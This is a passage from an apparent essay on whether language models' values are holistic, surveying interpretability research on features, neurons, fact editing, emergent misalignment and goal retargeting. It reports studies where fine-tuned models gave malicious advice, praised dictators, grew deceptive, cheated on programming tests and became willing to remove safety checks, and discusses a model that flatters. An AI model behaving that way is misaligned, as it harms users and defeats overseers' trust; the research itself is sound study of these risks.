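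Some value words may not have a clear meaning once the evaluation is removed. "Murder" without "wrong" leaves something like killing, but it is less clear what "cruel" without "bad" would leave, because it is hard to tell which acts are cruel without seeing what is bad about them. In a network, however, subtracting the general direction for good and bad from the direction for cruelty always gives a researcher a vector. She can then test whether that vector detects or influences anything. It may represent something she did not expect, just as the differences between Han and colleagues' prompted and unprompted directions turned out to be partly about following instructions.

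### What the features of real models look like

Grindrod also examined the features active in a small model at the word "growing" in an early sentence of *Moby-Dick*. Four were noticeably active. One responded to forms of "grow", another to words ending in "-ing", another mostly to contexts involving "me" or "myself", and the last to verbs about the body. Most of the meaning comes from the "grow" feature, but "grow" is hardly a simpler meaning than "growing". Grindrod picked this example because it was unusually clean. A random sample from a larger model included features for salt, roofs, air conditioning and sports injuries, which seem too specific to be basic ingredients of other meanings.

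This is partly because of how autoencoders learn. Suppose one feature responds to women's names and another to "Lily". Both would be active whenever "Lily" appeared, but training favours having few features active at once, so the autoencoder may instead learn a feature for women's names other than "Lily". A feature labelled "honesty" could have similar gaps. If another feature covered admissions of error, the honesty feature might be inactive for them, and an auditor who relied on it would underestimate how honest the model was.

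Grindrod concludes that features are further items with meanings of their own, not parts of word meanings. Like words, they lie closer together when their meanings are similar. Holism can therefore accommodate them, but only if they are countable. There is always another direction between any two, so if every direction were a feature, there would be infinitely many features, and it would be hard to see them as a network of separate points. Grindrod replies that meaning does not seem to work like this, since nobody expects to find a concept halfway between salt and air conditioning.

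That is convincing for salt but less so for values, because something halfway between honesty and tact sounds like a familiar virtue. But holism may not need the condition. There are endlessly many shades of colour, and each still has definite similarities to the others.

### Could a catalogue of features be complete?

Lewis Smith, a researcher at Google DeepMind whose 2024 essay Grindrod cites, accepts that networks represent many things as directions, but doubts the stronger hypothesis that they represent everything this way and that each direction has a single meaning people can understand. If this were true, a long enough catalogue of features would completely describe a model, and researchers could check its safety by checking each feature.

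Smith questions whether there is a natural list of simple concepts for the catalogue to contain. "Dog" could be a simple concept or a compound of all the breeds. Some directions may also represent steps in a computation, like the counter a program uses to track how many times it has repeated an instruction. Such a direction would have a clear function but correspond to nothing in the text, so someone who studied only the passages that activate it would probably mislabel it. Even an accurate label can leave most of what a feature does unexplained. The label "Arabic" would fit both a feature that responds only to the alphabet and one that also responds to grammar.

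A network might also follow a rule or have a value without representing it in any particular place. A chess program can move its knights correctly because many small routines interact, without any feature for the rule. Similarly, a model could be honest because it has hundreds of separate habits, such as admitting mistakes and not inventing references. A complete catalogue of its features might then have no entry for honesty. Smith's argument therefore implies that a search through a model's features can show that it represents something worrying, but cannot show that the model is safe if nothing worrying turns up.

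Some researchers have since moved away from the catalogue as a goal. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team used to focus on fully understanding models by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the past year, the team has turned towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model does not put into words. The team made this change because current safety problems are urgent, so it is weak evidence about whether a complete catalogue is possible.

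### Autoencoders that find different features

If the vectors an autoencoder learns, called its dictionary, were the model's own units, two autoencoders trained on the same model and data should learn the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. They counted a feature as shared if two matching methods paired it with the same counterpart, with a cosine of at least 0.7 both times, which allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees. Only 42% of features were shared in the small model Pythia 160M, and 30% in a larger dictionary for Llama 3 8B. When they compared nine dictionaries for the small model, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the other eight.

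Many of the unshared features still had good descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description was a good predictor of when it would be active. A convincing label therefore doesn't guarantee that another training run would find the same feature.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give a more reassuring account of the disagreement. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, a small, old language model. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The unstable features responded mainly to punctuation and fragments of words, and removing them harmed the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones.

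The unstable features also fell within much the same region of the space in every run, although each run divided that region differently. The same might happen with values. All 14 models in the study of moral foundations barely separated loyalty from authority, so one run might divide that region into loyalty and obedience, and another into duty to family and duty to superiors. A researcher could then locate the region reliably, but a feature labelled "loyalty" would partly reflect how one run happened to divide it.

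Features from two training runs may have matching directions and still do different things. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), which studies an image model, recommends testing separately whether removing the matched features has the same effect on the output. The study leaves open whether features that pass this test would get the same name in both runs.

### Features that split and combine

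The features found depend on the size of the dictionary as well as the starting point. A feature in a small dictionary often splits into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. In one case, a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, split into features for letters, digits and encoded text. A feature for honesty might likewise split into honesty about money, one's own mistakes and other people's work.

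Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether larger dictionaries only divide what smaller ones already contain. They added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and checked whether the smaller one then rebuilt hidden states more accurately. Some features made it less accurate because they repeated information it already had. Others made it more accurate, so the smaller dictionary had been missing some information.

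Larger dictionaries can also combine simple features into complex ones. Three colours and three shapes need only six features, and a blue square activates two, the ones for blue and square. A dictionary with nine features can have one for every combination, so a blue square activates only one. Training favours this because it favours activating fewer features. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the features of the first to split such combinations into simpler features. It split a feature for Einstein into several, including scientist, Germany and famous person. They concluded that the choice of dictionary size is subjective and that researchers should try several sizes.

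Autoencoders of every size lose some information. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison of different kinds of autoencoder, the rebuilt hidden states accounted for 83% to 90% of the variation in the originals. The missing information could be important, since most of the autoencoders in Liga and colleagues' study failed to capture the difference between the better and worse versions of a phrase.

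Williams and colleagues would not expect a single correct set of features anyway. Biologists can study an animal's organs, cells or molecules without deciding which is the true way to divide it, and the best choice depends on what they want to explain. This is a good reply to anyone who concludes from splitting that features are useless. But an auditor still needs her conclusions to hold whichever dictionary she uses. If a model seemed to give honesty a lot of weight under one dictionary and little under another, the difference would reflect the choice of dictionary more than the model.

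### Neurons as the model's own units

Part of this problem doesn't arise for neurons, because they are part of the model and stay the same whichever autoencoder a researcher trains. Even the neuron known for responding to both cats and cars may detect only one thing. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata concluded that the neuron detects a V shape common to both.

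Cammarata thinks that most other neurons with seemingly unrelated functions acquired them step by step during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". In the count that found one main function for about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, another 7% had two related functions and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. These figures depend on how many weak activations one includes. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

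Neurons do not have a fixed level of detail either. Cammarata trained an image model at sizes spanning a 300-fold range. Smaller versions had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for particular kinds. So splitting is not just a fault of autoencoders. A small language model might have one neuron for fairness and a large one a dozen, without either having the wrong concept.

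Shone and Dunlap studied both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the hidden state. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and that what it adds keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B makes "John" more likely both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel, but an automatic description based on when the neuron is active does not mention John. A label such as "honesty" could be wrong in the same way if it were based only on the passages that activate a feature, because those passages might not show what the feature does.

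Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. A model given these descriptions could tell passages that activate a neuron from random passages with 95% accuracy. But random passages are an easy comparison. A model given a description that mentions fairness should easily tell a dispute about wages from a recipe, but it might not tell passages about fairness from passages about generosity. Tigges and colleagues also acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

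Neurons have already proved useful for tasks close to detecting values. In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they add. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with them worked about as well as steering with trained methods.

Critics doubt that any of this amounts to understanding a model. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work.

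The evidence about neurons may also be compatible with the evidence about autoencoders. *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) suggests that superposition occurs in the hidden state, where space is limited, but not in the neurons, where it would cause too many errors. If that is right, researchers could find clean neurons and still struggle to find a unique set of features in the hidden states that those neurons read and update.

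### Telling a faulty tool from holism

When a feature labelled "fair" is unreliable, the cause could be the tool or the concept. Failures caused by the tool should shrink as methods improve, and much of the disagreement between dictionaries does. In Gerasimov and colleagues' tests, one type of autoencoder produced 11.8% unstable features and another 3.8%, although both rebuilt the hidden states equally well. *Aligned Training* (2026) describes a change to the training method that makes dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B agree more closely. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of features were stable when the autoencoder could use 64 at a time, 56% when it could use 128, and almost none when it could use 256. The language model's concepts did not change between these runs, so the instability must come largely from the tool.

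Some apparent improvements are not real. *Aligned Training* reports that an earlier method seemed to make dictionaries agree only because they had all started from the same point. Chanin, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that two standard measures of an autoencoder's quality should not be used and that others are noisier than researchers had assumed. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained their autoencoders for longer, the share of unstable features fell but levelled off at about 8%, so some disagreement remained. The remaining unstable features were mostly fragments and punctuation, whereas holism should cause the most trouble for rich concepts like fairness. GPT-2 may have few features for such concepts, so the same test on a large current model would be more informative.

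A faulty tool should also affect "bridge" as much as "fair". Steering experiments need the same kind of comparison between values and traits such as rhyme. The comparison can test whether values are a special case, but it cannot rule out meaning holism in general, which applies to "bridge" too. The researcher would have to watch for ambiguous words, which could look holistic merely because they have several meanings. "Fair" also describes weather and hair, and "bridge" is also a card game and a part of a ship. She should also match the words for frequency, because rare features tend to be less stable.

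Holism instead predicts that explanations will keep growing as the range of cases widens. In response to the work on neurons, testingthewaters (2026) argues in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that the range of prompts determines how hard a model is to interpret. A researcher could test holism's prediction by writing the shortest description that predicts a feature's activity to a fixed accuracy in 100 passages, then extending it to cover more varied sets of 1,000 and 10,000. For a feature labelled "bridge", the description might grow from 20 words to 30 and then to 32. If the description for "fair" grew from 20 words to 60 and then to 180, each new kind of case, such as wages, queues or inheritance, would be adding relations that the earlier description had missed. A better autoencoder should not stop this growth unless the feature was really a mixture of several features,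 each with a short description of its own.

Short descriptions of single neurons would not be enough to pass this test. As inneratom-ai found, larger models use more neurons for each token, so each neuron used in a judgment of fairness could have a simple description even as the number of neurons grew with model size. The researcher would have to measure the length of the whole explanation, including the description of each neuron and of how the neurons combine.

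## Can one value be changed without changing others?

A researcher who could fully explain a model's concept of fairness might still be unable to make the model care less about fairness without also making it less honest. That depends on how the network stores the two values. People usually assume that a person's values are separate, so they don't conclude that a man has become cruel when they hear that he has stopped caring about punctuality.

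### Sixteen sentences in one small network

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, found the same assumption in the way people talk about beliefs. In their examples, Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten only that his car keys are in the refrigerator. Alice may have two reasons to go to her office, to send e-mail and to see her assistant, and it makes sense to ask which one made her go. On this view, beliefs and desires are separate states that people can gain or lose one at a time, and one can cause behaviour without the others contributing. They called this propositional modularity. It differs from Fodor's modularity because a belief could be a separate item even in a system that uses all of its information.

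They then built a network that seemed to have no separate beliefs. Network A had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Each input was a string of 16 ones and zeros that stood for a sentence, such as "Dogs have fur". Training continued until the output was above 0.9 for ten true sentences and below 0.1 for six false ones. The network also accepted "Cats have legs", which it had not been trained on. It stored what it had learned in 68 connection weights and five biases (constants that units add to their inputs), and many of these contributed to every answer. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that no part of the network was the belief that dogs have fur, and that it made no sense to ask whether this belief had helped to produce a particular answer.

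Network B learned the same sentences as Network A and one more, "Fish have eggs". The two networks' weights differed in many places, and none of the differences corresponded to the extra sentence. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that if human memory works like this, then beliefs do not exist, just as phlogiston turned out not to exist. They took no position on whether it does.

The comparison between the networks is weaker than it looks. If the two started from different random weights, as is usual, they could have ended up very different even after learning identical sentences. A better test would train Network A on the new sentence and check whether its original sixteen answers stay the same.

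Ramsey and colleagues also admitted that their network might store each sentence separately in some unnoticed way, and that discovering this would seriously undermine their argument. The two neurons that jointly stored the harm of an act are an example of how such storage could work. But a direction in the hidden states answers only part of their argument. People still believe that kangaroos are marsupials while they are thinking about something else, and in a network only the weights persist in that way.

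In *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, Egan (1995) replied that states can be separate at one level of description without being separate at the level below. Geneticists treat the gene for sickle-cell anaemia as a unit with its own effect, although its chemical structures may have no distinct role in biochemistry. Egan also cited a very simple network, described by Forster and Saidel, that spreads its storage over many connections but still lets someone add or delete a single item. This is a good reply to the claim that beliefs do not exist, but it is less helpful for editing a network, because the editor still has to find a change in the weights that alters only one state.

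### Two values that share their weights

Ramsey and colleagues thought that their argument extended easily from beliefs to desires, and it extends to values in the same way. Suppose a model has two weights, w₁ and w₂, which together determine how much it cares about honesty (H) and loyalty (L):

H = 0.6w₁ + 0.8w₂

L = 0.8w₁ + 0.6w₂

Neither weight affects only honesty (H). The smallest change that lowers H by 1 is to reduce w₁ by 0.6 and w₂ by 0.8, but this also lowers loyalty (L) by 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. An editor can still lower H by 1 without changing L by raising w₁ by 2.14 and lowering w₂ by 2.86. The two effects on L cancel because 0.8 × 2.14 and 0.6 × 2.86 are both about 1.71. This edit is about 3.6 times as large as the first.

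Shared weights make it harder, but not impossible, to change one value alone. Training will not normally do this unless it is set up to, because it tends to change the weights in whatever way most quickly improves performance on its examples. If nothing in the examples rewards the model for staying loyal, its loyalty will fall along with the value being reduced.

### Editing facts

Researchers have more experience editing facts than values. A common approach was to find where a model stores a fact and then change the weights there. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether this made sense, using 652 facts stored in GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters.

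The experimenters located each fact by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They added random noise to the vectors for the subject of a sentence. In one example, noise on "The Space Needle" cut the probability that the next word would be "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. They then restored the original activity a few layers at a time. If the probability recovered, those layers carried the fact.

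Hase and colleagues also edited the facts, changing the weights of one layer to make the model give a chosen false answer. The edits worked about equally well whether or not tracing had identified that layer. The correlation between tracing results and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13) at the layer researchers usually edited, and close to zero at most others. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

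One likely reason is that layers add to a running sum, so a large enough addition at one layer can outweigh the others' contributions. Tracing may still correctly identify where the model normally gets the fact. But a successful edit to honesty would not show that honesty was located where the edit was made, and knowing its location would not show where to edit.

Hase and colleagues judged edits by whether they carried over to paraphrases and did not affect similar subjects. An edit about Paris should not change answers about Marseille. These tests leave out the consequences of the new fact. A model that now places the Eiffel Tower in Rome should also stop recommending it to visitors with a day in Paris. Cohen and colleagues tested such consequences in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) and found that edited models often failed to infer them. Stating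 the new fact in the prompt worked better. Even the direct effects of editing may be weaker than they seemed. In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), Yang and colleagues tested edited models on question answering under more realistic conditions and found a success rate of about 39%, compared with about 97% in earlier reports.

Editing one fact in a model tends to change too few related beliefs. If the model's beliefs depended on one another as closely as Quine thought ours do, changing one should change many others. Edits may spread too little because editing methods target a single sentence and so never affect whatever connects the model's beliefs.

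### Bad code and broad misconduct

Training a model to change one behavior can also change its behavior in unrelated areas. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, or trained it further, on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The resulting model wrote insecure code without warning the user, and it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, including praise for dictators. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

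The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions, but in only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. They also trained models on secure code, and on the same insecure code in requests that gave a harmless reason for it, such as a course on security. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), these models did not show the same effect. The spread of misalignment therefore seems to depend on what the code implies about whoever wrote it.

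Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got similar results at OpenAI by training models on bad advice about health, law, personal finance and other subjects. One model that had learned to give wrong advice about car maintenance suggested crimes to someone who needed money. The effect also appeared when the researchers rewarded a model for wrong answers without showing it any examples.

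Some results are less clear. When Nadaf repeated the comparison between insecure and educational code on a model with 14 billion parameters, the insecure code produced misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time and the educational code 4.5 to 8.0%, the reverse of the expected order. The speed of recovery is also in doubt. Wang and colleagues found that about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the misalignment in GPT-4o, and that a similar amount of correct health advice left only 0.5% of answers misaligned. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026), which used financial advice, reproduced the misalignment but found that much of an apparently rapid recovery disappeared once the good answers were not longer than the bad ones.

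### The search for a shared cause

Several groups have looked inside such models for what connects narrow training to broad misconduct. Soligo and colleagues (2025) built a steering direction by contrasting a misaligned model's aligned and misaligned answers. Wang and colleagues report that adding this direction to a normal model made it misaligned, and that removing it from several misaligned models made them behave better. The same method produced directions for particular kinds of misconduct.

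Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after training on bad data, then steered GPT-4o with each one. The feature they called "toxic persona" had the most control over misalignment. In ordinary text, it was most active for quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. Several of the other leading features concerned sarcasm. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice and also do other bad things.

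Later work on smaller, open models supports much of this. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning on misaligned data strengthened features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation in four models. Steering a model with a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

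The spread may even depend on particular attention heads. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned three copies of a model with 3 billion parameters on bad medical, financial and sports advice. Out of 368 heads, they picked the five in each copy that did most to move the hidden state towards misalignment, and three heads were on all three lists. They then replaced the output of each copy's five heads with that of the original model:

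| Training data | Misaligned before | After replacing the five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The experiment used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each, so the exact figures are uncertain. Like the ten heads that matter for verdicts, these heads may also serve other functions.

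### Removing the shared part

Nadaf tested more directly whether the spread needs a shared structure. He had a 14-billion-parameter model process the same answers twice, first with a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and then with one describing the speaker as careful. Since the answers were identical, any difference in the hidden states came from the description of the speaker. For each of four subjects, he kept the four directions that captured most of this difference. The directions for different subjects overlapped by 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with less than 0.001 for random directions.

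He then fine-tuned the model on bad data, removing these directions from the hidden states throughout. The rate of misaligned answers was 0%, compared with 27.7% after normal fine-tuning and 27.5% when he removed random directions instead. Adding the directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. The directions partly overlap with the assistant axis that Lu and colleagues found, but removing only the part that does not overlap also reduced the rate to 0%.

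In the first of these experiments, the model also failed to learn the bad advice itself, so the result cannot show that the shared directions carry a lesson from one subject to others. The model may need those directions to learn the lesson at all.

Removing the directions after fine-tuning was much less effective. Removing them while the model wrote its answers eliminated only about 36% of the misalignment, and three attempts to edit the weights failed. In one, Nadaf cleared the directions from the weights, but a small push in the hidden states brought the misconduct back as easily as before. About 97% of the structure had formed again inside the space he had cleared. Knowing which directions reveal and influence the misconduct was little help in finding which weights to change, much as Hase and colleagues found with facts.

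### How evenly misconduct spreads

If one direction explained everything, training on bad data should produce more or less of a single mixture of faults. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, provide the best test so far. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misconduct, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, with about 400 questions for each. They left out questions on the subject of the training data. They scored each change as a share of the room left for it to get worse:

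change = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A rise in deception from 60% to 80%, for example, scores 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5. The average change was 0.23 after training on bad data and −0.02 after training on matching good data.

The eight kinds of misconduct mostly rose and fell together. One underlying pattern, in which all eight increase, accounted for 77.5% of the variation. The next accounted for 9.8% and was mainly deception, and a third, mainly willingness to help with weapons of mass destruction, accounted for 4.1%. The researchers summarised this as an effective number of dimensions:

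1 / (0.775² + 0.098² + 0.041² + …) ≈ 1.6

The result would be 8 if the eight kinds varied independently and to the same extent, and 1 if they always moved together.

This is weaker evidence for a single shared trait than it seems. Before the calculation, Domingues and colleagues subtracted the average profile of each dataset, which left mainly differences between models. Those differences were large, with an average change of 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, whose design may have limited what fine-tuning could alter. If some models learn more than others from the same training, all their faults will rise together, whether or not one direction is responsible.

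Other results from the same study show that different kinds of misconduct can change separately. Among pairs of fine-tuned models that scored the same on Betley and colleagues' eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of misconduct. Training on insecure code and training on bad mathematics both produced a score of zero on those questions, but insecure code raised discrimination by 0.18 and bad mathematics raised deception by 0.31. Gemma-4-31B, one of the two newest models, changed almost only in deception, which rose by 0.425, while no other kind of misconduct rose by more than 0.066. But it was already deceptive on 70% of the test questions, so the actual increase was only about 12 percentage points.

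Wang and colleagues also found that different changes to a model produced different mixtures of bad behavior. Strengthening the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts without making it less accurate, while strengthening a satire feature did reduce its accuracy. Models that had learned to cheat on programming tests showed no misalignment on the main test, but they became more deceptive and more willing to remove safety checks. Even within a single model, narrow training affects the answers to some questions more than others. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's activations from before the narrow training to partly predict which questions it would later answer badly.

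Honesty seems partly independent of the rest of a model's conduct. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning on risky financial advice raised Llama-3.3-70B's rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then steered the fine-tuned model with an honesty direction from the original model. With one method, the honesty score rose to 79.4%, well above its original level, but 24.2% of answers were still misaligned. If honesty and the rest of the model's conduct depended on a single quantity, restoring one should have restored the other.

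### Dependence between values or a shared character

These results may show that values depend on one another, as the Quinean claim suggests. Training would weaken one value, and others would change until the whole set fit together again, much as they would for someone seeking reflective equilibrium. Alternatively, training may strengthen a single trait, such as the tendency to write as a villain would, and that trait may affect everything else. The spread would then be evidence against Quinean dependence, and researchers could locate its cause.

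The breadth of the misconduct suggests that it comes from a shared trait rather than from a need for consistency among values. Someone who stops caring whether his advice about brakes is right has no obvious reason to think better of robbery in order to be consistent. But a character in a story who gives dangerous advice on purpose may well be a thief too. Models learn from text in which such faults occur together, even though none of them justifies the others. The stories about villains that Vetter and colleagues found fit this explanation.

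The uneven profiles are evidence against a single trait, but they don't show that values depend on one another. A handful of directions, such as ones for malice, deceit and sarcasm, could produce these profiles if each had its own typical mixture of faults. The changes would support dependence only if they followed the connections between the values themselves.

Betley and colleagues' educational control does not show whether training on insecure code strengthens a villainous trait or makes the model's other values adjust. When a request gives a good reason for insecure code, writing it suggests a decent author, so the training should not strengthen a villainous trait. The good reason also removes any conflict between writing the code and caring about other people, so the model's other values would have nothing to adjust to.

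The two readings can also be combined. Nadaf describes an account on which the model infers from its training examples what kind of author to imitate. That inference could draw on any detail of the examples, and the model could still represent the result along one direction, like the total in the hundred-fact network.

### An experiment to separate them

Most of the existing studies vary the subject of the bad advice. A better test would vary the value that training weakens. Researchers could train one copy of a model to care less about promises and another to care less about kindness, then measure how much each copy's concern for loyalty and for animal suffering declines. The results might look like this:

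| Value weakened | Loyalty and animal suffering, if one trait drives both | Loyalty and animal suffering, if values depend on one another |
|---|---|---|
| Promises | 6 and 2 | 6 and 1 |
| Kindness | 9 and 3 | 2 and 8 |

If a single trait causes both declines, their ratio should stay at 3 to 1 whichever value the training weakens, even if the declines themselves get larger or smaller. This assumes that the effects grow in proportion to the trait, which the researchers would have to check. If values depend on one another, the ratio should differ from one value to another.

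Since several separate traits could also change the ratio, the researchers would need to repeat the training with the shared directions removed, as Nadaf did, while still letting the model learn to care less about promises. If loyalty then stayed the same, the shared directions had caused its earlier decline. If loyalty still declined but concern about animal suffering did not, dependence between the values would be the better explanation.

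Researchers could also keep the speaker's character fixed and vary only the reason for breaking promises. In one set of examples, a kind and thoughtful person might break them because she thinks nobody owes anyone anything. In another, the same person might break them because everyone involved has agreed to treat promises as provisional. Only the first reason threatens loyalty. If values depend on one another, loyalty should decline more after the first set than after the second. If the examples affect loyalty only through how kind or villainous the speaker seems, both sets should have the same effect on it.

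Soligo and colleagues' later work suggests another measure. *Follow the Gradient* describes a finding that broad misalignment is a more stable training solution than the narrow lesson alone and fits the training examples better. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), Soligo and colleagues (2026) also studied how to avoid the broad change by adding a training penalty that grows as the model's answers depart from those of the original model. Narrow changes therefore seem possible but appear to require a stronger intervention, like the larger edit that lowered honesty and left loyalty alone. Researchers could weaken promise-keeping and compare the penalty needed to hold loyalty steady with the one needed to hold concern for animals steady. If loyalty consistently needed the larger penalty, even with the shared directions removed, promise-keeping and loyalty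 would be connected by more than a common character.

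## Do networks have a separate part for goals?

Loyalty and promise-keeping may be hard to separate from each other, but both could still be separate from a model's knowledge and planning ability. A ship's crew can sail to a different port without relearning navigation. If a network works like this, researchers could replace its goal without changing its knowledge or planning. Fodor argued only that utilities and perceptions must combine somewhere before anyone can act. The separable-goal hypothesis adds that a distinct part of the network holds the goal, where researchers could read or replace it.

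### Pointing the search at a new goal

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, stated this idea most clearly in 2022, in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. His proposal, "Just Retarget the Search", assumes that a trained AI contains a general-purpose search process, which can look for ways to reach whatever goal it is given. It also assumes that the AI has learned a concept that would make a good goal, such as what its user intends. Researchers would find both and make the concept the goal of the search. The goal that training had produced would then no longer matter. Wentworth admits that either assumption could fail, and he would not rely on the method for a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

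Critics questioned the search process in the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. One used the example of Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with specialised rules of thumb about which moves are likely to win. Someone who wanted it to collect as many pawns as possible could keep the search, but those rules and the program's tables of solved endgames would be of little use. Another critic pointed out that a system has time to consider only a tiny fraction of possible plans, so much of its behaviour depends on which plans it considers, and a new goal might not change which ones those are.

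Wentworth replied that many rules of thumb work for any goal in a given environment. In a maze, straight-line distance is a useful guide to any destination. He also argued that people redirect their own planning all the time, and gave the example of a colleague whose job had included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. This shows that a person can plan for almost any task. But the colleague presumably took on these tasks because of things he already cared about, and the example does not show that anyone could replace those concerns.

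### Values that depend on the situation

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed a rival view, shard theory. According to *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Berkeley research centre CHAI, they think human values are influences on decisions, called shards, that become active in particular contexts. Rewarding experiences create shards. If a friend's smile feels rewarding, the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to tell a joke, become more likely in similar situations. Several shards may be active at once and push a person towards different plans.

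If networks are like this, replacing one shard would leave the others in place, and no single edit would give the network a new goal. But each shard could still have a location, so shard theory does not imply the diffuse anatomy that Fodor expected. It also does not imply that reasons change sign, because a shard could influence decisions in the same direction whenever it is active.

### Preferences and errors that produce the same behaviour

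Observing what a system does may not reveal which goals it has. Davidson worried about telling values from beliefs, and Ramsey's tickets could separate those for someone who chose consistently. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops the assumption that people choose well, and the difficulty it describes comes from their errors of reasoning. It describes a person by a reward function, which scores the available actions, and a planner, which turns those scores into behaviour.

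Suppose a language model can either flatter a user or tell her the truth, and it always flatters. At least three explanations fit:

| Value of flattery | Value of truth | How the model chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | It picks the option with the higher value |
| 0 | 1 | It picks the option with the lower value |
| 0 | 0 | It flatters whatever the values are |

We cannot tell which explanation is right by observing more behaviour, because each one predicts flattery every time. The same problem arises for any behaviour, since for any reward function there is some planner that would produce that behaviour from it.

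Choosing the simplest explanation would not distinguish the first row from the second. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the values and the planner, and reversing both the values and the rule for choosing adds almost nothing to that length. A realistic account of a person would probably be longer than any of these odd explanations, because it would have to include the person's biases in detail. For example, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changes how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The claim about realistic accounts is a conjecture, because the proofs cover only the odd explanations, and they assume a reasonable programming language.

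The argument is less damaging to an auditor than to someone who wants to serve another person's preferences. It assumes an observer who already knows what the agent would do in every situation, and an auditor with that knowledge would have nothing left to predict. The explanations imply different results when someone changes the system. Correcting the faulty reasoning in the second row would make the model start telling the truth, while improving the reasoning in the first row would only make it flatter more skilfully.

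### Labelling the parts

Looking inside a network only partly removes the difficulty. Suppose a network stores two numbers, multiplies them, and flatters if the result is positive. A researcher finds that both numbers are −1. She could call one number the value the network places on flattery and the other a faulty rule for choosing, so that the network prefers the truth but chooses badly. Or she could call their product, 1, the value it places on flattery, so that the network prefers flattery and chooses well. Changing either number to 1 would make the network tell the truth, so a successful edit would not show which description is right.

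She would have better grounds for deciding if one of the numbers also affected the network's choice of routes and chess moves. That number would look like part of a general method of choosing, and the other would look like a value. But she would be assuming that values concern particular outcomes and that planning serves many of them.

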